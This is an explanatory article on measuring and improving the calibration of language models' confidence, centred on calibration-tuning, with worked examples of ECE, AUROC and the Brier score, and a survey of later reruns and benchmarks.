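# Calibration-tuning and the calibration of long answers from language models

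## What it means for a language model's confidence to be calibrated

A large language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so a reader who wants to act on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be correct. Researchers call an estimate of this likelihood the model's *confidence*, a number from 0 to 1 that the model, or an estimator built on it, assigns to an answer. The model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often its answers are correct, so that 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

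Two lines of research try to produce this agreement. In calibration-tuning, a grader marks a model's answers right or wrong, and researchers train the model to predict these marks. Long-form calibration deals with answers of several sentences, some of which may be true and others false, so a single mark of right or wrong doesn't fit. Some researchers grade the whole answer on a scale, and others assign a confidence to each sentence or to each claim, a short statement that a grader can check separately.

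### The probability of a sentence and the probability of being right

Language models already compute probabilities, and it is natural to ask why anyone needs a further estimate. At each step the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer is the probability of the whole sequence s:

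P(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_N | s₁, …, s_N₋₁)

This number is the chance that the model, sampling freely, would write exactly these words, not the chance that the words are true.

The probability a model assigns to a particular wording can differ from the probability that its answer is correct, partly because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" with probability 0.45, "It is Canberra" with 0.30, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.20 and "Sydney" with 0.05. The model gives the right city 95% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 0.45. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, compare this to adding a synonym of an existing option to a multiple-choice test. A sensible model would split its probability between the two synonyms,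 so each would look less likely than the idea they share.

Length also lowers sequence probability. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens has a sequence probability of about 0.35 and an answer of forty tokens about 0.015, even if the longer answer only restates the shorter one. The usual fix is to average over tokens. The most common measure is perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)), which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It removes the direct penalty for length, but an odd phrasing of a true statement still scores badly. Kapoor and colleagues tested perplexity on a version of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with the answer options removed so that the model had to write out its answer. Perplexity generally did not predict which answers were correct, and it did not become more useful as models became more capable. On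 the ordinary multiple-choice version, where the answer is a single letter, the probability of the chosen letter did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in stronger models.

Another fix is to sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and add up the probabilities within each group. This handles paraphrase directly, but it requires about ten generations per question instead of one, and a second model to compare the answers in pairs.

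Even when the answer is a single letter, the probability a model gives that letter can be a misleading measure of its confidence if the model reasons in text first. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they planned to compare letter probabilities with the confidence that models wrote out. Once the reasoning contains the words "the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

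Researchers therefore often ask the model directly about its answer. The model can write a number after the answer ("Confidence: 90%"), which is called *verbalised confidence*. Or the researcher can ask a follow-up question, called an *uncertainty query*, about whether the proposed answer is correct, and allow only "yes" or "no" as a reply. The confidence is then P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), calculated from the probabilities of the two replies. Here the token probabilities refer to correctness, because each reply is a judgement of the answer. With either method, researchers still have to measure how reliable the confidence is.

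### Calibration, discrimination and three measures

This example lists ten answers from an imaginary model, with the model's confidence in each answer, the grader's verdict, and the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
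| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.5 | no | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |

Six of the ten are correct, and the average confidence is also 0.6, because the model's overconfidence at 0.9 cancels out its underconfidence at 0.5. Comparing only these two averages therefore makes the model look perfectly calibrated.

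*Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents the cancelling. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. At 0.9 three of four answers are right, a gap of 0.15. At 0.5 three of four are right too, a gap of 0.25. At 0.2 neither is right, a gap of 0.20. So

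ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If the six answers at 0.5 and 0.2 share one bin, their average confidence is 0.4, their accuracy is 0.5, and the ECE drops to 0.12. If all the answers share one bin, the ECE is zero. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same binning method, and with few answers per bin, much of the measured gap may be due to chance.

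*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' absolute level. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Each correct answer at 0.9 ties with one incorrect answer and ranks above the other three, for 3.5 points. Each correct answer at 0.5 ranks below answer 4, ties with answer 8 and ranks above the last two, for 2.5 points. The total is 3 × 3.5 + 3 × 2.5 = 18, so the AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

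The *Brier score* is the mean of the last column, 1.92/10 = 0.192. Lower is better.

A forecaster that gives each of the ten answers the overall pass rate, 0.6, as its confidence has an ECE of exactly zero, because all the answers fall into one bin and 60% of them are right. But every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and nobody could use these scores to decide which answers to check. Calibration can also fail while discrimination holds. Halving every confidence in the table keeps the answers in the same order, so the model's AUROC remains 0.75 while its ECE rises to 0.34. Because a low ECE means little by itself, papers on the subject normally report a ranking measure beside it. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so the constant forecaster scores worse than the model (0.240 against 0.192) despite its ECE of zero.

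These measures assume that each answer is either right or wrong. Long answers can be partly correct, so assessing their calibration requires an extended measure such as ECE-M, which computes the calibration error separately for each level of correctness.

### Proper scoring rules

Why square the error? Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the forecaster states q. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The penalty is (q − 1)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected penalty is

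E[(q − Y)²] = p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q²
= q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), the uncertainty of the question itself. The remaining term, (q − p)², is smallest when q = p. A forecaster therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it actually holds, and a score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

Some plausible penalties are not proper, meaning that an honest report does not always minimise the average penalty. One example is the absolute difference between q and Y. If p is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a claim of complete certainty has an average penalty of only 0.30. Training a model on this penalty would therefore teach it to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, the honest report does better, with an average penalty of 0.21 against 0.30 for the claim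 of certainty. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, is also proper, and most language-model training already minimises it.

The same identity applies to the scores of the ten answers, with the accuracy at each confidence level in place of p. The squared gaps contribute 0.4 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.042. The remaining uncertainty within the levels contributes 0.4 × 0.1875 + 0.4 × 0.1875 + 0 = 0.150. For the constant forecaster, the two parts are 0 and 0.240. It has no calibration error, but its total is higher because it doesn't separate the safe answers from the doubtful ones.

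### Methods of adjustment and training

*Temperature scaling*, which recurs throughout this literature, divides the logits by a number T before the softmax, without changing the model. T is chosen on held-out data. For a yes-or-no query with T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become odds of 3 to 1, and a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The same increasing function applies to every confidence, so the ranking of the answers does not change, and neither does the AUROC.

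*Supervised fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on example outputs, raising the probability it assigns to them. *Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) reduce the computing resources this takes by freezing each large weight matrix and training only a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. At rank 8, which Kapoor and colleagues used, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

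Other methods don't need an example of the ideal output. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a reward function scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference.

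### How current models stand

Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, based on AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual questions. In November 2026 it reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

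Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. So GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer in 59% of the cases where it did not give the right one, not in 59% of all cases. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42%, so it gave fewer than five wrong answers per hundred questions.

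This rate measures abstention, not calibration, because its formula doesn't include confidence. Suppose a model attempted every question, gave its wild guesses a confidence of 0.1 and got one in ten of them right. It would be perfectly calibrated on those guesses and still have a rate of 100%. Models guess partly because, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out, a test that rewards right answers and never penalises wrong ones makes it worthwhile to attempt every question.

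Other tests do ask models to state their confidence, and the models are poorly calibrated on them. On Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, calibration errors in August 2025 ranged from 34 to 89 percentage points. These errors are calculated with a root-mean-square version of the ECE, which gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's figures for February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 46, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly with an error of 50.

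Those numbers probably overstate the general problem. The exam includes only questions that several leading models had failed, and selecting questions this way will make almost any model look overconfident. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested that around 30% of the answer key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, in which case some models that were justifiably confident would have been marked wrong.

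Michael and colleagues tested how difficulty affects calibration by giving six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. On 86 logic problems from the American law school entrance test, GPT-4o was overconfident, stating 86% confidence and getting 36% right, while o3 was underconfident, stating 82% and getting 97% right. On easy science questions, nearly all the models were underconfident. As questions get harder, accuracy falls more steeply than confidence, so overconfidence grows. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the *hard-easy effect*.

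A logic test and a science quiz differ in much besides difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the true probability. For a predicted age k and a margin r, it is the sum, over every age from k − r to k + r, of the chance of living to that age multiplied by the chance of dying at it. A question's difficulty is one minus the highest probability that any prediction could achieve.

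The models' average stated confidence rose with the margin, but by much less than the true probability did. At a margin of one year, their stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. At twenty years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

The models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated than the ordinary chat models. Their predictions were only slightly more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%), but their average ECE was 0.037 against 0.150, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48. Claude Haiku 3 was at the opposite extreme. It stated about 80% confidence on average, and its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, as happens when confidence barely changes with the question.

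Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. A check of the models' written reasoning found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only 0.1% of its responses, and its ECE was still only 0.040. Memorised tables therefore cannot explain the whole advantage, and the hard-easy effect persisted when Michael and colleagues kept only the responses without such signs. It is unclear how far the result applies to the models of late 2026.

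Many organisations fine-tune a model on their own task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how this affects confidence scores that are not themselves trained, but are computed from token probabilities or from the agreement between repeated outputs. It tested six models of up to 14 billion parameters on three tasks (translation into Afrikaans, questions about a passage, and school mathematics) with twelve scores, giving 216 combinations. The paper evaluates the scores with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is based on how the quality of the remaining outputs changes as outputs are discarded, starting with the least confident. A ratio of 1 means the scores do as well as ordering the outputs by true quality, and 0 means they do no better than a random order. The paper calls this calibration, but the ratio depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures what is usually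 called discrimination.

After fine-tuning, the ratio was worse in 112 combinations, 43 of them significantly, and better in 104, 47 of them significantly. This is partly because fine-tuning makes a model's outputs more probable overall. The average token probability of Llama 3.1 8B rose on 53% of the passage questions from one pass through the training data to the next, and in most of those cases the answer had not improved. The rise can reflect how closely a question resembles the training data, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

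The near-even split may be an artifact of how entropy was scored. In all eighteen pairings of model and task, the changes in average token probability and average token entropy have opposite signs and almost the same size, such as +0.209 and −0.208 for the small model BART on translation. Entropy is high when a model is unsure, so if it was used to rank outputs without reversing its sign, every improvement in one score would appear as a deterioration in the other, and the totals would be roughly even whatever fine-tuning did. Ranking by average token probability alone improved after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 pairings, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

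The results also depend on the baseline. Before fine-tuning, some of the models were not really attempting the task, so a confidence score had little to rank. When *Confident in a Confidence Score* uses the model after one pass through the data as the baseline, 110 of the 216 combinations still get worse by the end of training, but only two significantly. The large shifts come early, as the model learns a new task, and a threshold set on the original model's scores needs rechecking after that.

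## How calibration-tuning trains a model to judge its answers

Calibration-tuning trains a model's confidence directly, by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the grader's marks. Fine-tuning a model on a new task also shifts its confidence scores, but doesn't necessarily make them more reliable. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues introduced the method in *Calibration-Tuning*, at a workshop in March 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues compared several versions of it in a longer NeurIPS paper later that year. They trained versions of Llama-2 and Mistral from 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the results are more useful for comparing the parts of the method than for predicting how well it would work on the leading models of late 2026.

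### Two precursors from 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured how confident Anthropic's models were in proposed answers, without training them further. Each prompt contained a question, a proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The confidence was the probability the model gave to "(A)". It was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt had no examples, but reasonably calibrated when the prompt included twenty examples from the same task.

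In another experiment, the same group did train a model, but to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The trained predictor was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. It was often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion, where it was mostly underconfident.

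In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then fine-tuned it to follow each answer with "true" or "false", depending on whether the answer was correct. They called this method the indirect logit and used it as a comparison for their main interest, confidence that the model writes out.

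The indirect logit did well on multiplication and division. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.1 percentage points, against 8.5 for a constant forecast chosen on the training problems. It did badly on questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming a prime below 208, where the gap was 38.4 points, against 31.1 for the constant forecast. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on these questions, and its confidence stayed far too low.

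Kapoor and colleagues combined the two ideas by asking about correctness after the answer and training on individual verdicts, but they drew their training questions from a much wider range of subjects than arithmetic.

### From a question to a training example

The procedure starts with questions that have known answers. Kapoor and colleagues took theirs from 16 public datasets, which cover school science, mathematics, common sense, reading comprehension and logical inference. For the NeurIPS paper, they sampled about 20,000 questions and held out 2,000 examples for temperature scaling. They kept MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, for testing.

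The model then answers every question, with a few solved examples in its prompt. It writes the most probable token at each step, so each question yields one answer. For multiple choice, a program checks whether the model's letter matches the reference answer. For written answers, another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compares the answer with the reference.

Next, the researchers append the uncertainty query to the question and the answer. The query reads "Is the proposed answer correct?" and offers the options "(i) no" and "(ii) yes". If the model named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the grader marks the answer wrong and the target reply is "i". If it named Canberra, the target is "ii".

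Training then raises the probability of the target reply. The loss is computed only on this reply, so the model does not learn to repeat the wrong answers in its training text. In both papers, a run was 10,000 steps of 32 examples each. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, this took about four days on a single NVIDIA V100, a data-centre chip from 2017.

Once the model is trained, getting its confidence in a new answer takes one more pass through it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes a later method that reads confidence in the same way, using "Yes" and "No" as the replies. The method generates a single token and retrieves the probabilities of the twenty most likely candidates. If either reply is not among the twenty, its probability is treated as zero. This adds very little computation to that needed for the answer.

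### The loss

Let P be the prompt with its solved examples, Q the question, Â the model's answer, U the uncertainty query and C the grader's verdict. The loss for one example is

L = −log p(C | P, Q, Â, U)

where p counts only the two permitted replies. Suppose the model gives "ii" a probability of 0.12 and "i" a probability of 0.04, and spreads the other 0.84 over unrelated tokens. After normalisation the two replies have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the answer was right, the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.288, and if it was wrong, the loss is −log 0.25 = 1.386.

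This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, and it produces graded confidence even though every label is a plain yes or no. Take ten similar answers that the model cannot tell apart, of which six are right. If the model gives all ten a confidence of 0.8, the average loss is

−0.6 × log 0.8 − 0.4 × log 0.2 = 0.778

At a confidence of 0.6 the average is 0.673, and no other single number gives a lower one.

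Training reaches this point by following the slope of the loss. Let z be the logit of "ii" minus the logit of "i", so that the confidence is q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of the loss with respect to z is q − 1 for a right answer and q for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.8, each of the six right answers pushes z up by 0.2 and each of the four wrong answers pushes it down by 0.8. The totals are 1.2 up and 3.2 down, so the confidence falls. At 0.6, the totals are 2.4 in each direction, so the confidence stays the same.

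The loss can fall further if the model learns which of the ten answers are more likely to be right. Suppose it finds a feature that splits them into two groups of five, with four right answers in the first group and two in the second. Giving the first group a confidence of 0.8 and the second 0.4 lowers the average loss to 0.587. Training on this loss therefore encourages discrimination as well as calibration.

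It can also encourage memorisation. Each training question has only one answer and one verdict, and a run of 10,000 steps passes over a set of 20,000 examples about sixteen times. A model that memorised the verdicts could bring its training loss close to zero by being nearly certain every time, and would then be overconfident on new questions. Kapoor and colleagues use the held-out examples to apply temperature scaling after training, which can correct this overconfidence.

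### Errors in the grades

The loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals the rate at which the grader passes similar answers. The grader must make no mistakes for this rate to equal the rate at which those answers are correct.

Written answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, which only require matching letters. The simplest rule is to accept any answer that contains the exact text of the reference answer. This rule rejects "NYC" when the reference is "New York City", and it accepts a rambling answer that mentions the right name among several wrong ones. The instructions to GPT-3.5 therefore tell it to ignore small formatting differences and to reject a response that offers two different answers.

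Kapoor and colleagues compared these graders with human graders, who were some of the paper's authors. Llama-2 13B answered questions from five MMLU subjects without seeing the answer options, and each grader's verdicts gave an estimate of the model's accuracy. The table shows how far each estimate was from the human one, in percentage points.

| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
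| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

GPT-4 was closest to the human estimate on average, but the researchers used GPT-3.5 because it was faster and cheaper. In anatomy and mathematics, GPT-3.5 was further from the human estimate than the crude substring rule.

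These gaps understate the number of wrong labels, because opposite mistakes cancel. If a grader wrongly passed 10 answers in 100 and wrongly failed 10 others, its accuracy estimate would be exactly right even though 20 of the 100 labels were wrong.

A simple model shows what such mistakes do to the trained confidence. Suppose the grader passes a wrong answer with probability a and fails a right one with probability b. If answers of some kind are right with probability p, the grader passes them at a rate of

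p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

and the loss pulls the confidence towards this rate. When a and b are both 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes a confidence of 0.82, and 0.1 becomes 0.18, so the model is too cautious at both ends. A lenient grader, with a = 0.1 and b = 0, raises every confidence below 1, for example from 0.6 to 0.64.

If the same grader also marks the test, as GPT-3.5 did here, the measured ECE does not reveal the problem, because it compares confidence with the grader's verdicts rather than with the truth. The grader's errors would not change how the answers rank by confidence if its error rates were the same everywhere, but the table suggests that they vary, since the gap for GPT-3.5 ranges from 2.3 to 14.8 points. A model trained on such labels may learn to be more confident in subjects where the grader is lenient.

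One possible remedy is to discard the verdicts in which the grader has low confidence, but graders are not well calibrated either. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested language models on three grading datasets and found that the confidence they reported was better calibrated than other measures of confidence, such as agreement between repeated gradings. Even so, the reported confidence had an average ECE of 0.197 for the smaller models and 0.142 for the larger ones.

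### Keeping the tuned copy close to the original

Training on the reply changes weights that the model also uses to write its answers. Kapoor and colleagues limit this side effect by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = L + κ × JSD(p₀, q)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability distribution over the next token, q is the tuned copy's distribution, and κ sets the weight of the penalty, which was 1 in the workshop paper. The penalty applies at the tokens of the reference answer. JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

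JSD(p₀, q) = ½ KL(p₀ ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p₀ + q)

KL(p ‖ m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/m) over tokens drawn from p. Suppose the original model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tuned copy gives them 0.5 each. Then the probabilities under m are 0.7 and 0.3, the two KL terms are 0.116 and 0.087, and the penalty is 0.102. The penalty is zero when the distributions are identical and never exceeds log 2, about 0.693.

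A more common choice is the KL divergence between the two models, without the average m. KL(p₀ ‖ q) becomes very large if the tuned copy gives almost no probability to a token that was likely under the original, so the copy has to keep some probability on everything the original might write. KL(q ‖ p₀) lets the copy put most of its probability on one of the original's likely options and drop the rest. Kapoor and colleagues saw no obvious reason to prefer either behaviour and chose the Jensen–Shannon version because it gave the best results.

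Averaged over six models, the penalty lowered the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.702 to 0.716. It therefore mainly corrected the level of confidence, with little effect on how well the answers were ranked. This is surprising, because the penalty applies to the answer and not to the reply. It probably happens because the same adapters affect both, so keeping the answers from changing much also limits how far training can push the replies towards certainty.

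The penalty does not fully remove the side effect. In the workshop experiments, the original Llama-2 7B, after ordinary instruction tuning, answered 49.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, and the calibration-tuned copy answered 47.0%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore let the original model answer and use the tuned copy only to judge. This gave an ECE of 12.1%, compared with 13.6% when the tuned copy did both. They attribute the difference to a slight drift in the tuned copy's answers, since the estimator works best on answers like those of the original model.

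Using two models takes little extra memory when the training uses low-rank adapters. The computer holds one set of base weights and switches the adapters on for the uncertainty query and off for everything else. The claim in the workshop paper's abstract that calibration-tuning does not affect accuracy depends on this arrangement.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained adapters only to predict accuracy, without trying to preserve the answers. The adapted network could no longer answer questions, so they took the answers from the original model. Their training target was the exact probability that the original model gave to the correct option, rather than a single verdict. A target such as 0.6 does not push the model towards certainty, which may be why they could train it without a penalty.

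### Three ways to produce the confidence

The NeurIPS paper compares three forms of the method, which differ in what the training changes and in how the model expresses its judgement.

| Form | What the training changes | Source of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small neural network that takes the frozen model's last-layer features as input | Output of the small network |
| LoRA | The small network and low-rank adapters inside the model | Output of the small network |
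| LoRA + Prompt | Low-rank adapters inside the model | Probabilities of "i" and "ii" after the uncertainty query |

Comparing the probe with LoRA tests whether the original model's features already contain what is needed to predict correctness, or whether they need to be trained too. On multiple-choice MMLU, the probe beat the untrained baselines. On the version with written answers, LoRA + Prompt clearly outperformed the probe, so good performance required training the features as well. Training the features also helped in the workshop paper, although that comparison used multiple-choice questions. A linear classifier on frozen features had an ECE of 20.3%, against 12.1% for calibration-tuning.

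LoRA and LoRA + Prompt differ only in whether the model expresses its judgement in language. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the language prompt was important for good performance. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier tried both kinds of output and used a separate output layer because the language version brought no major gains in early tests. But their language version asked for a percentage before the model had answered, which is a different task from choosing yes or no about an existing answer.

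### Results on the 2023 models

The workshop paper's main test used multiple-choice MMLU and an instruction-tuned Llama-2 7B. When the researchers used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence, the ECE was 22.7%. Asking the model the uncertainty query without calibration-tuning lowered the ECE to 15.3%, and calibration-tuning lowered it further to 12.1%. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the query alone.

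The verdicts themselves improved more with training. The share of answers that the model judged correctly, which the paper calls query accuracy, rose from 53% to 64%. The untrained verdicts were barely better than always saying "no", which would have scored 50.7% because the model got that share of the questions wrong. Calibration improved in 39 of the 57 subjects, and query accuracy improved or stayed the same in 52.

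Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, was the closest competitor. It reached an ECE of 12.5% when fitted on MMLU's own training questions, compared with 12.1% for calibration-tuning, which used no MMLU questions in training. When fitted on held-out datasets from the training collection, temperature scaling had an ECE of 31.0%, which is worse than no scaling. A temperature corrects the average overconfidence on one set of questions, and that correction can be wrong for another set. Calibration-tuning's advantage in calibration is therefore largest for someone who does not know what questions users will ask. Someone with a few hundred graded questions of the right kind could get a similar ECE from temperature scaling with much less computation, but the ranking of the answers would stay the same.

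Another baseline, contextual calibration, replaces the question with a meaningless string such as "N/A" to measure a model's bias towards particular options, then corrects for that bias. Its ECE was 29.9%.

The workshop paper does not report an AUROC, so query accuracy is its only evidence about discrimination. The NeurIPS paper reports AUROC for Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the instruction-tuned variant of each. On written answers to MMLU, the untrained method of sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning could give good calibration but discriminated very poorly. Another untrained method, having the model write out its confidence as a number, discriminated about as well as the weaker trained versions but was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

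Across the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models, untrained prompting methods were no better calibrated on more accurate models. Their AUROC rose slightly with accuracy, but even the best method's AUROC remained well below that of the weakest calibration-tuned model, Llama-2 7B.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked whether the trained confidence depends on the length of the answer, as the probability of a sequence does. They found no consistent relationship across the MMLU subjects.

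Grading is often the most expensive step, especially if it needs an expert, so the researchers varied the number of training examples from 200 to 20,000. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained query and the sampling method on written answers. More examples further improved both calibration and discrimination, but the gains shrank after about 5,000. A company with its own specialised questions could plausibly have people grade 1,000 answers, which would also avoid most of the errors a language model makes when grading.

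### Reruns and changes since 2024

In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) repeated calibration-tuning on four newer models as a baseline for their own method. They followed the original data recipe, kept the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested on both forms of MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam that often has more than four options per question. Each cell of the table gives the ECE and then the AUROC of calibration-tuning.

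| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU, written answers | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% / 0.63 | 8.8% / 0.71 | 21.5% / 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.1% / 0.65 | 9.4% / 0.69 | 20.4% / 0.57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.2% / 0.57 | 10.8% / 0.68 | 17.8% / 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.2% / 0.52 | 22.9% / 0.56 | 38.0% / 0.50 |

For the first three models, the rerun reproduces the original calibration results on MMLU, with ECEs between 8% and 12%. Discrimination is weaker, particularly on multiple choice. Mistral Small's confidence has an AUROC of 0.57, so it is only slightly more informative than a constant confidence, which can also have a low ECE. On MMLU-Pro's harder questions, the ECE roughly doubles and the AUROC falls to between 0.54 and 0.57.

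The method failed on Qwen2.5 32B. The tuned copy's verdicts on the multiple-choice questions were right only 37% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. One unlucky training run probably doesn't fully explain this, because the written-answer version had its own training data and also did badly. The training settings came from experiments on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and they may not suit a larger one.

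Khanmohammadi and colleagues propose a method that leaves the original model frozen. For each token of an answer, it shifts the model's final internal state in five steps of increasing size, each in the direction that makes the token less likely, and records how easily the model switches to a different token. A small classifier trained on graded answers turns these measurements into a confidence. On multiple-choice MMLU, the method's ECE was between 5.8% and 6.5% for all four models, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.83. On written answers, its ECE was again lower than calibration-tuning's for every model, but calibration-tuning ranked the answers slightly better for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

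The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the researchers searched for the best design of their own classifier but ran calibration-tuning with its published settings. It still weakens one conclusion of the NeurIPS paper, in which a simple probe that used frozen features directly gave poor results. A frozen model can evidently support a good confidence score if the classifier gets richer measurements.

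*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also uses graded answers, but it trains correctness predictors that work even for models outside their training data. It recommends a separate calibration step after training, much like the temperature scaling in the NeurIPS paper.

Yax and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence that training helps. They trained ten open models, including Qwen3.5 9B and Phi-4, on science, medicine and arithmetic questions, and tested them on held-out topics. Before training, the models wrote their expected accuracy as a number, which had an average correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model and every dataset. Part of this gain may come from the change of format, because the trained confidence came from a probe rather than a written number. On questions unlike the training data, the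 trained confidence tended to follow how consistently a model chose the same answer, whether or not that answer was right.

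## What the tuned model has learned and where it transfers

A calibration-tuned model could predict a grader's verdicts in several ways. It could check the answer against what it knows about the subject. It could ignore the answer and recognise the kinds of question it usually gets wrong, but then it would give the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Or it could rely on a signal inside its own network that no other model can access, such as a failed attempt to recall a fact, which would make it no use for judging another company's model.

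### Checking the answer or recognising the topic

Kapoor and colleagues compare topic recognition to predicting a friend's mistakes in foreign languages. A listener who speaks none of the languages can still recognise which one the friend is speaking and look up how often the friend makes mistakes in it.

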